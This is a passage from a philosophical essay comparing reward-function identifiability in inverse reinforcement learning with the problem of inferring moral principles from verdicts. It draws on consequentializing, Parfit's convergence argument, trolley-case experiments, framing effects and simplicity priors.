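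An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a moral reason that the worker doesn't have. Suppose the worker has a discount factor of 0.9 and reward A, which gives 9 for delivering and 0 for everything else. Counting the bonus for randomness, being on the road is worth 9.15, so at the depot the worker values setting out at 0.9 × 9.15 = 8.23. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.5 can explain only 0.5 × 9.15 = 4.57 of this. If the observer sets the rewards for staying and abandoning at zero, they must attribute the other 3.66 to a reward for setting out. The observer concludes that the worker values setting out for its own sake, when the worker is only more patient than the observer thought.

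These errors can be reduced. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues, who tested models drawn from behavioural psychology, found large errors in the inferred rewards but smaller ones when the models were more accurate. Rawls's conditions on competent judges have a similar purpose, since a judge with all the facts and nothing to gain is more likely to give verdicts that reflect a principle. But the observer still has to assume something about how rational people are. Skalse and Abate also point out that a wrong reward function may do no harm when the aim is to imitate someone, but it matters when the aim is to understand their motives. A philosopher looking for the principle behind our verdicts has a similar aim.

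### A goal or a duty

Even if we understood a judge perfectly and had all of their verdicts, we might not know why an act is right. Reward A seems to express the goal of getting the village its food. Reward B, which gives 8.1 for setting out and −9 for abandoning the task, seems to express the view that taking on the task is good and that whoever takes it on has a duty not to abandon it. Under the identifiability theorems, A and B are equivalent because they lead to the same conduct.

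However, the two readings agree only if nothing except the worker's own decision can stop the trip. Suppose that half of all trucks on the road meet a landslide, and that useful work at the depot makes staying worth 6. On A, setting out is worth ½ × 8.1 = 4.05, so the worker should stay. A worker who meets a landslide hasn't deserted anything, so on the duty reading of B setting out is still worth 8.1, and the worker should go. To agree with A here, B must deduct 9 for the landslide, just as it does for abandoning the trip. But then B hardly describes a duty, since a landslide could break it, and it looks more like the original goal in a different notation.

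Potential shaping may therefore yield fewer rival moral principles than it first appears to. But principles that agree in every case can still differ in other ways. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together these determine which options are permissible.

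One of their examples is a norm of politeness on which a guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. At least two theories fit this norm:

| Theory | What matters | How it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid greed | Whether a piece is the biggest on offer | Counts against taking it |
| Be generous | Whether taking a piece leaves a bigger one for someone else | Counts in favour of taking it |

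If no two pieces are the same size, every piece is either the biggest or leaves a bigger one behind, so the theories agree. They can disagree when two pieces tie for biggest, but changing "a bigger one" to "one at least as big" in the second theory makes them agree again.

A reward function that assigns 0 to taking the biggest piece and 1 to taking any other fits both theories. An observer could identify this reward function exactly, including its unit and zero point, and still not know which theory the guest accepts. The identifiability theorems don't measure this further kind of underdetermination, because a reward function assigns a number to an act without specifying which of the act's properties the number depends on.

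Dietrich and List compare the situation to a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about science. Two theories can fit all the same observations but explain them differently. Some philosophers think a scientific theory only has to fit the observations, so it matters little which one we choose. Others think at most one of the explanations is true. Dietrich and List hold that anyone who cares about the reasons for moral verdicts should take the second view about ethics.

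### Producing rivals by recipe

Marius Baumann develops the comparison with science in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025). Some philosophers of science have tried to give a recipe for producing a rival to any theory, to show that every theory has one. André Kukla's recipe produces a rival which says that the original theory holds only while someone is observing and that different laws apply the rest of the time. No observation could tell the two theories apart. In the chapter *Going Algorithmic*, Baumann argues that consequentializing is a recipe of this kind for ethics.

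A reverse recipe, "deontologizing", starts with a consequentialist theory. The first step is to list every act the theory requires or forbids and turn the list into commands. The list only restates the verdicts, much as a reward of 1 for each required act does, so the second step is to add a different explanation. Portmore suggests how a Kantian could accept the verdicts of utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total well-being. The Kantian need only claim that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give everyone's interests equal weight in maximising well-being. If both recipes work, every plausible moral theory has at least one rival with the same verdicts.

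Neither recipe is sure to work. Dietrich and List agree with Brown that some theories can be consequentialized only by redescribing the options in unilluminating ways. A copied list of commands gives no guidance about new cases, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence, unless someone groups the commands into more general principles.

Paul Hurley has a more basic objection. In a 2013 passage that Baumann quotes in another chapter, *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Hurley says that the ranking of outcomes in a consequentialized theory can be "an explanatory fifth wheel". If we rank keeping a promise above breaking it only because we already believe that breaking it is wrong, the ranking can't explain why it is wrong. Baumann replies that this objection concerns how someone found the theory, and that another person could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting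 their views about outcomes and acts until they fit together.

That seems right in principle, but a rival's plausibility then depends on whether anyone could find its ranking believable without first knowing the verdicts. This is doubtful if the ranking makes a lie I tell today far worse than many of my later lies put together.

In a later paper, *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that the recipe fails even for Kant's and Aristotle's theories. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. Paying is the right act, but on Hurley's reading of Kant the gangster doesn't act as duty requires, because he doesn't pay out of respect for the moral law. A ranking that puts "he pays" at the top leaves out this second verdict. Replacing "he pays" with "he pays for the right reasons" would include it, but Hurley thinks the ranking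 would then only repeat Kant's theory. His argument depends on treating the second verdict as one about the act. Someone who thinks it is about the gangster's character can still consequentialize the rest of the theory.

### The same mountain

Baumann accepts that recipes alone make a weak case and looks for rivals that nobody built to match each other. The main example comes from Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) reconstructs Parfit's argument roughly as follows.

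1. On the best version of Kant's theory, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. Everyone has reason to want what is best from an impartial point of view, and nobody's other reasons decisively outweigh this one.
3. So the principles that everyone could rationally will are those whose universal acceptance would make things go best. These are also the principles of the best version of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules with the best results.
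4. They are very probably also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism.

Parfit concludes that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". The second step of his argument is the most doubtful. Suppose the best principles would require Ann to die so that five strangers can live. The step works only if her reasons for wanting to live do not decisively outweigh her reason to want the best outcome, and many critics think they do. Baumann also notes that defenders of all three traditions have accused Parfit of misrepresenting their views.

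If the argument succeeds, though, no new case can separate the three theories, because their verdicts follow from the same principles. They still differ on whether an act is right because everyone could will the principle behind it, because the principle has the best results, or because nobody could reasonably reject it. Simplicity doesn't favour any of them either, since each adds one short explanation to the same principles.

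A single example of this kind in science would affect only one field, but Baumann thinks one is enough in ethics because each of these theories is supposed to cover all of morality. Parfit hoped that agreement between the theories would answer people who infer from moral disagreement that there are no moral truths. Baumann argues that such agreement gives sceptics a new argument, since even if the theories agreed on every verdict, we couldn't tell which explanation is true.

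### Celsius and Fahrenheit

James Dreier, one of the main defenders of consequentializing, denies that there is anything left to explain. He thinks that a moral theory and its consequentialized version are notational variants, like the statements that water boils at 100° Celsius and that it boils at 212° Fahrenheit. He argues that we have no idea of a good outcome beyond the idea of an outcome we should choose, so calling equality good adds nothing to saying that it helps to make an act right.

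S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), answers with a theory that Nozick sketched, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one being's happiness against another's. Under the constraint, an act is simply forbidden or permitted. Because the two parts of the theory work differently, Schroeder finds it natural to say that only happiness concerns how good an outcome is, and that goodness is only one of the things that determine what we should choose.

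Schroeder also points out that consequentializers can't all be right. Portmore recommends consequentialized theories as more attractive than the originals, which can't be true if, as Dreier holds, they are the same theories. A third group consequentializes theories only because the results are convenient to work with. Schroeder doesn't object to this in principle, but warns that a consequentialized theory can specify what people should do without explaining why.

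Dreier's view fits reward functions better than it fits moral theories. Doubling every reward is like changing from one temperature scale to another. Engineers can also treat reward A and a fully shaped version of it as two notations for one task, because they only want a reward function for the behaviour it produces. A moral theory usually has further uses. In one of Schroeder's examples, a doctor could secretly vaccinate children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would call this wrong even though its outcome is better. A consequentialized version of their theory ranks the vaccination below every permissible act, so it no longer records that the outcome would have been better. Both the original theory and the consequentialized version forbid the vaccination. But if goodness also guides hope and regret, as Schroeder suggests it might, only the original explains why a doctor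 who rightly refrains could still regret that the children went without the vaccine.

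## Do the theorems overstate it?

Most of the identifiability theorems describe an observer who can't change the environment and only watches what people do. A moral philosopher can invent a new environment whenever one would help, and can ask people about things their behaviour doesn't reveal. Verdicts may therefore narrow down the possible moral principles more than the theorems suggest.

### One lever, two cases

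A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent stands beside a lever. In the Switch case, pulling the lever diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Drop case, pulling the lever opens a trapdoor that drops one person onto the track, where their body stops the trolley. The agent starts in the same state and has the same two actions in both cases. The cases differ only in what pulling the lever causes, which is the kind of variation that removes ambiguity in the two-environment theorem.

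Here are four reward functions, with the amount by which each ranks pulling above leaving the lever alone:

| Name | Penalties | Switch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 for each death | 4 | 4 |
| Killing | 1 for each death, and 10 more if the agent kills anyone | −6 | −6 |
| Means | 1 for each death, and 10 more if the agent uses someone's death as a means | 4 | −6 |
| Lever | 1 for pulling, 5 for not pulling, nothing for deaths | 4 | 4 |

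Suppose the verdicts are that the agent should pull the lever in Switch but not in Drop. The Switch verdict rules out Killing, and the Drop verdict rules out Deaths and Lever, so only Means is left. If people would pull in both cases, Deaths and Lever are left. Lever is a shaped version of Deaths, so nothing in Switch could separate them. A case with a disconnected lever can, because pulling it makes no difference on Deaths but is still better by 4 on Lever.

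If we also knew how much better or worse pulling is, we could measure what makes the difference. Let f be the reward for an act and v the value of what follows it, and ignore discounting. The advantage of pulling is

Switch: f(pull) + v(side effect) − f(leave) − v(five die)

Drop: f(pull) + v(means) − f(leave) − v(five die)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only v(side effect) − v(means). On Means this is 4 − (−6) = 10, the size of the extra penalty.

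Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls inferences of this kind "contrast arguments". They change one factor, hold the rest fixed and attribute any difference in the verdict to that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* explains that many philosophers think such arguments depend on the assumption that values add up. If factors interact, one contrast doesn't show how much a factor matters in other cases. For example, killing an innocent person seems much worse than letting one die, but killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker die. A reward function can represent this by giving the two situations different rewards, but then a contrast in one situation gives no information about the other.

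The subtraction also assumes that f(pull) is the same in both cases. If rewards may depend on the next state, pulling the lever and diverting the trolley can have a different reward from pulling it and dropping someone. The contrast still shows that killing as a means is worse by 10, but not whether the 10 is a penalty for the step in which someone becomes a means or for the resulting state, in which someone has died as a means. Moving the penalty from one to the other is potential shaping, an ambiguity that remains in every environment. So trolley cases might convince us that using people matters without showing whether the act or its outcome is bad, which is much of what deontologists and consequentializers disagree about.

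Invented cases can also limit the effect of errors in the data. Cao and colleagues point out that even when two environments identify the reward function in principle, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer if the environments are too alike. Suppose the trapdoor is only 10 percentage points more likely to open in one case than in another. The difference between the verdicts is then a tenth of what we want to measure, so we have to multiply it by ten, which also multiplies any error in it by ten. In invented cases, we can avoid this by changing the chance from 0 to 1. Certainty about what will happen is therefore useful here, though people often complain that it makes trolley cases unrealistic.

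*Revisiting external validity* objects that the trolley cases philosophers pair usually differ from each other in several ways at once. For example, in Push, the best-known alternative to Switch, the agent shoves someone into the trolley's path by hand. Push differs from Switch both in using a person as a means and in involving physical contact, whereas Drop involves no contact.

For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy, to rate Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 3.7 for Switch, 4.5 for Drop and 5.3 for Push. Half of the 1.6 gap between Push and Switch appears only when there is physical contact, so someone who compared only those two cases could wrongly attribute the whole gap to using a person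 as a means. In *How to Use Imaginary Cases in Normative Theory*, Dowding argues that such problems are not a decisive objection to imaginary cases in general, and that critics should say which use of a case is invalid and why. Here the invalid use is comparing Push with Switch to test how much using a person as a means matters, and comparing Drop with Switch instead corrects it.

### Questions that behaviour doesn't answer

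The behaviour of someone who never lies or steals doesn't show which they think is worse. Because they never incur the penalty for either, their behaviour gives only a lower limit on the size of each penalty. But we can ask them, and their answer compares the two.

Judgements about lotteries are more informative still. Ordinary verdicts left the badness of a broken promise anywhere between 5 and 360 minutes of a stranger's toothache. Let P be the badness of breaking the promise and T the badness of 180 minutes of toothache. If someone judges that T is worse, we learn that

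P < T.

Now suppose they judge that certainly breaking the promise is exactly as bad as an even chance of the toothache. Then

P = ½T,

and the inequality has become a ratio. If every minute of toothache counts equally, the promise is worth 90 minutes. Few people have such exact judgements, but rough ones help too. If breaking the promise is worse than a 40% chance of the toothache and less bad than a 60% chance, it is worth between 72 and 108 minutes.

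This calculation assumes that the judge weighs outcomes by their probability, but someone who believes in a risk threshold may not. Another lottery can test the assumption. A judge who accepts P = ½T should also think that a 10% chance of breaking the promise is exactly as bad as a 5% chance of the toothache. If they disagree, their judgements don't come from a reward function, and the ratio is meaningless.

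People can also say which features of an act count for or against it. For example, a guest can tell us whether they are avoiding greed or being generous, which a reward function for taking cake may not reveal.

### Combining the evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to interpret many kinds of evidence about a reward function. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice, and ask which options the person had and what behaviour each option stands for. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so they presumably prefer the robot standing still to what it was about to do. Jeon et al. assume that people choose among their options as the partly random agent does.

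The options matter because what a statement means can depend on what else the person might have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot not moving at all, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Jeon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to praise and blame, citing evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. This seems true of moral praise too. If we praise a thief for returning half the money, we don't mean that keeping the other half is right.

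In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, that shows that walking on the rug is bad. But if both paths end at the goal, the comparison doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration reveals more, because the person could have walked anywhere, including away from the goal. When the researchers let a program choose which kind of evidence to request, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Moral philosophers often work in a similar order, starting with clear cases and then using pairs of cases to refine a principle.

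Jeon and colleagues combine the evidence by multiplying the probabilities. If a verdict is four times as likely on one reward function as on another, and a lottery judgement is three times as likely, together they favour the first by 12 to 1. This is correct only if, given the reward function, neither judgement affects the other. Moral judgements often fail this condition. After the trolley cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether helping several people by harming one is better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face to face. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. If people adjust their principles to fit the cases they have just judged, treating the principle as separate evidence counts some evidence twice.

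Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. But they find that, within one environment, most kinds of data have similar ambiguities. Asking several kinds of question about one case may therefore add less than asking about a different case. Their theorems don't cover judgements about reasons.

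In later experiments, the feedback closest to reasons is "descriptive feedback", which assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested it along with ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and preferences between descriptions. The researchers simulated all six types from known reward functions, trained a separate model on each and averaged the models' predictions. For one simulated running robot, the average worked as well as the best single type. For a simulated walker, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Descriptions were among the most useful types and held up relatively well when the researchers added errors. But the program had grouped the situations and calculated their average rewards itself. A person would have to know which situations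 are alike, and a value for a group still doesn't explain what makes its members good or bad.

### Units and zero points

Within a single theory, the unit and zero point of the rewards usually don't affect what anyone should do. But adding a constant to the reward for each step can affect it when some courses of action last longer than others, because the longer ones gain more.

The unit matters again when someone is unsure which theory is true. Suppose an agent in Drop has 70% confidence in Deaths, on which pulling the lever is better by 4, and 30% in Means, on which it is worse by 6. If the agent weights each theory by its probability, the expected advantage of pulling is

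0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1,

so the agent should pull. Doubling every penalty in Means changes none of that theory's verdicts, but the sum becomes

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8,

and the agent should leave the lever alone.

Here both theories give each death a penalty of 1, which suggests a common unit. But a theory of virtue or of rights may have no item in common with Deaths. Lotteries don't help to find a common unit, since they reveal ratios only within a theory. Behaviour doesn't help either, because if one theory's followers make fewer mistakes, the theory may treat more as being at stake, or its followers may be more careful.

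The zero point makes no difference to this calculation, because adding 100 to both acts under Means raises both expected values equally. It does matter for some other ways of combining theories, such as multiplying their scores, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose one act scores 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while another act scores 4 and 3. The products are 9 and 12, so the second act wins. If we add 10 to both of the second theory's scores, the products become 99 and 52, and the first act wins. Changing a theory's unit doesn't affect which act wins, because it multiplies both products by the same number. So whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on how we deal with moral uncertainty, which is disputed in ethics.

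### Wording and order

This extra evidence is useful only if people's judgements are reasonably stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the trolley cases. People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, and people who saw it after Push or Drop gave it 4.2. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the average moved from slightly good to slightly bad. If 4.2 is the right rating, Switch may no longer eliminate Killing, the reward function that penalises any killing by the agent.

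The order also affected whether people rated the cases differently. When Switch came first, 24% of respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The two-environment theorem requires the reward function to be the same in both environments. If seeing one case changes how people judge the next, the difference between their ratings partly reflects that change.

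Lottery judgements did even worse. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some respondents read how many people would "be saved", and others read how many would "die". A similar problem concerned a nuclear accident.

| Wording | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Others who chose the gamble |
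|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 32% | 43% |
| "Die" | 79% | 83% |

If we infer values from these choices, someone who takes the gamble in the disease problem thinks saving 800 people is more than four times as good as saving 200, and someone who refuses the gamble thinks it is less than four times as good. Most philosophers' choices implied one answer under one wording and the opposite answer under the other.

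Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems showed effects at least as large as other philosophers did. Telling half of all respondents to consider other ways of describing each case, and making them wait 15 seconds before answering, didn't reduce the effects either.

There are more charitable interpretations. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", in which case the two wordings describe different options and both choices may be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have made the same choices when the problem came second, but participants' preferences were closer to an even split. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell interpret order effects as signs that people reason about consistency, so that someone who has condemned Push becomes less willing to approve of Switch. Rawls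 would welcome revisions of that kind. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* disputes the evidence and notes that it consists of three papers, all on order effects. Consistency also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine which of the two judgements people should change, and the order of the cases shouldn't decide that.

Researchers can control for some of these effects. *Moral judgment reloaded* reports that the word "kill" makes people more inclined to do nothing and "save" makes them more inclined to act, so its dilemmas include both words in the description and neither in the question. This makes answers easier to compare, but it doesn't show which wording reveals what people really think.

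Judgements about general principles may be steadier. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, found that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later study, about 60% of philosophers accepted the doctrine whichever case came first.

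### The simplest principle that fits

Philosophers want a principle to be simple and to explain the verdicts as well as match them. Requiring an explanation rules out any reward function that merely gives 1 to each required act, along with most of the rivals that fit a finite list of verdicts.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use simplicity in a similar way. They study a partly random agent whose reward function may change from one step to the next. In one example, an agent explores a grid until it is thirsty, looks for water and then heads home. Of all the sequences of reward functions that fit the behaviour, they look for one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping each reward function for as long as it fits the behaviour. They prove that no sequence with fewer changes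 fits.

In their experiments the true reward function changed five times. Given the agent's exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from examples, it found fewer:

| Observed histories | Average number of changes found |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With little data, the estimates are so uncertain that a reward function with one change fits them well enough. Likewise, a philosopher who prefers the simplest principle that fits a short list of uncertain verdicts should expect to miss some real moral distinctions.

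Shehab and colleagues also try a different measure of simplicity, the number of underlying features needed to build all the reward functions. In one test, they built the true reward function from only two features, being at home and being at the water, in a changing mixture. Their method recovered both features, and the inferred rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour in new grids with barriers or sticky squares. This shows that a preference for simplicity works when the truth is simple, but nobody has shown that the truth about morality is simple.

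The two measures can also disagree. An agent that alternates between wanting water and wanting to go home has only two features but many changes. In ethics, one principle may recognise a single value but need many exceptions, while another recognises several values and needs none. Which principle is simpler depends on whether we count values or exceptions. Simplicity also can't help us choose between equally simple explanations, such as those of Parfit's three theories, or between an agent's values and their exact opposites.

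Simplicity, fit and explanation lead to different principles even in the trolley cases. Deaths is the simplest, with one penalty, but it treats Switch, Drop and Push alike. Means adds a second penalty and can explain why people rate Drop worse than Switch. To explain why they rate Push worse still, we would need a third penalty, for physical contact. That would fit the ratings best, but it is hard to believe that contact matters in itself. Only 16% of the philosophers who had seen Push said that harming someone in a personal way is morally worse.

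A defender of Deaths can dismiss the reaction to Drop as a bias, just as a defender of Means can dismiss the reaction to physical contact. The defender of Deaths can also point out that 70% of the people who saw Drop before Switch rated the two cases the same.
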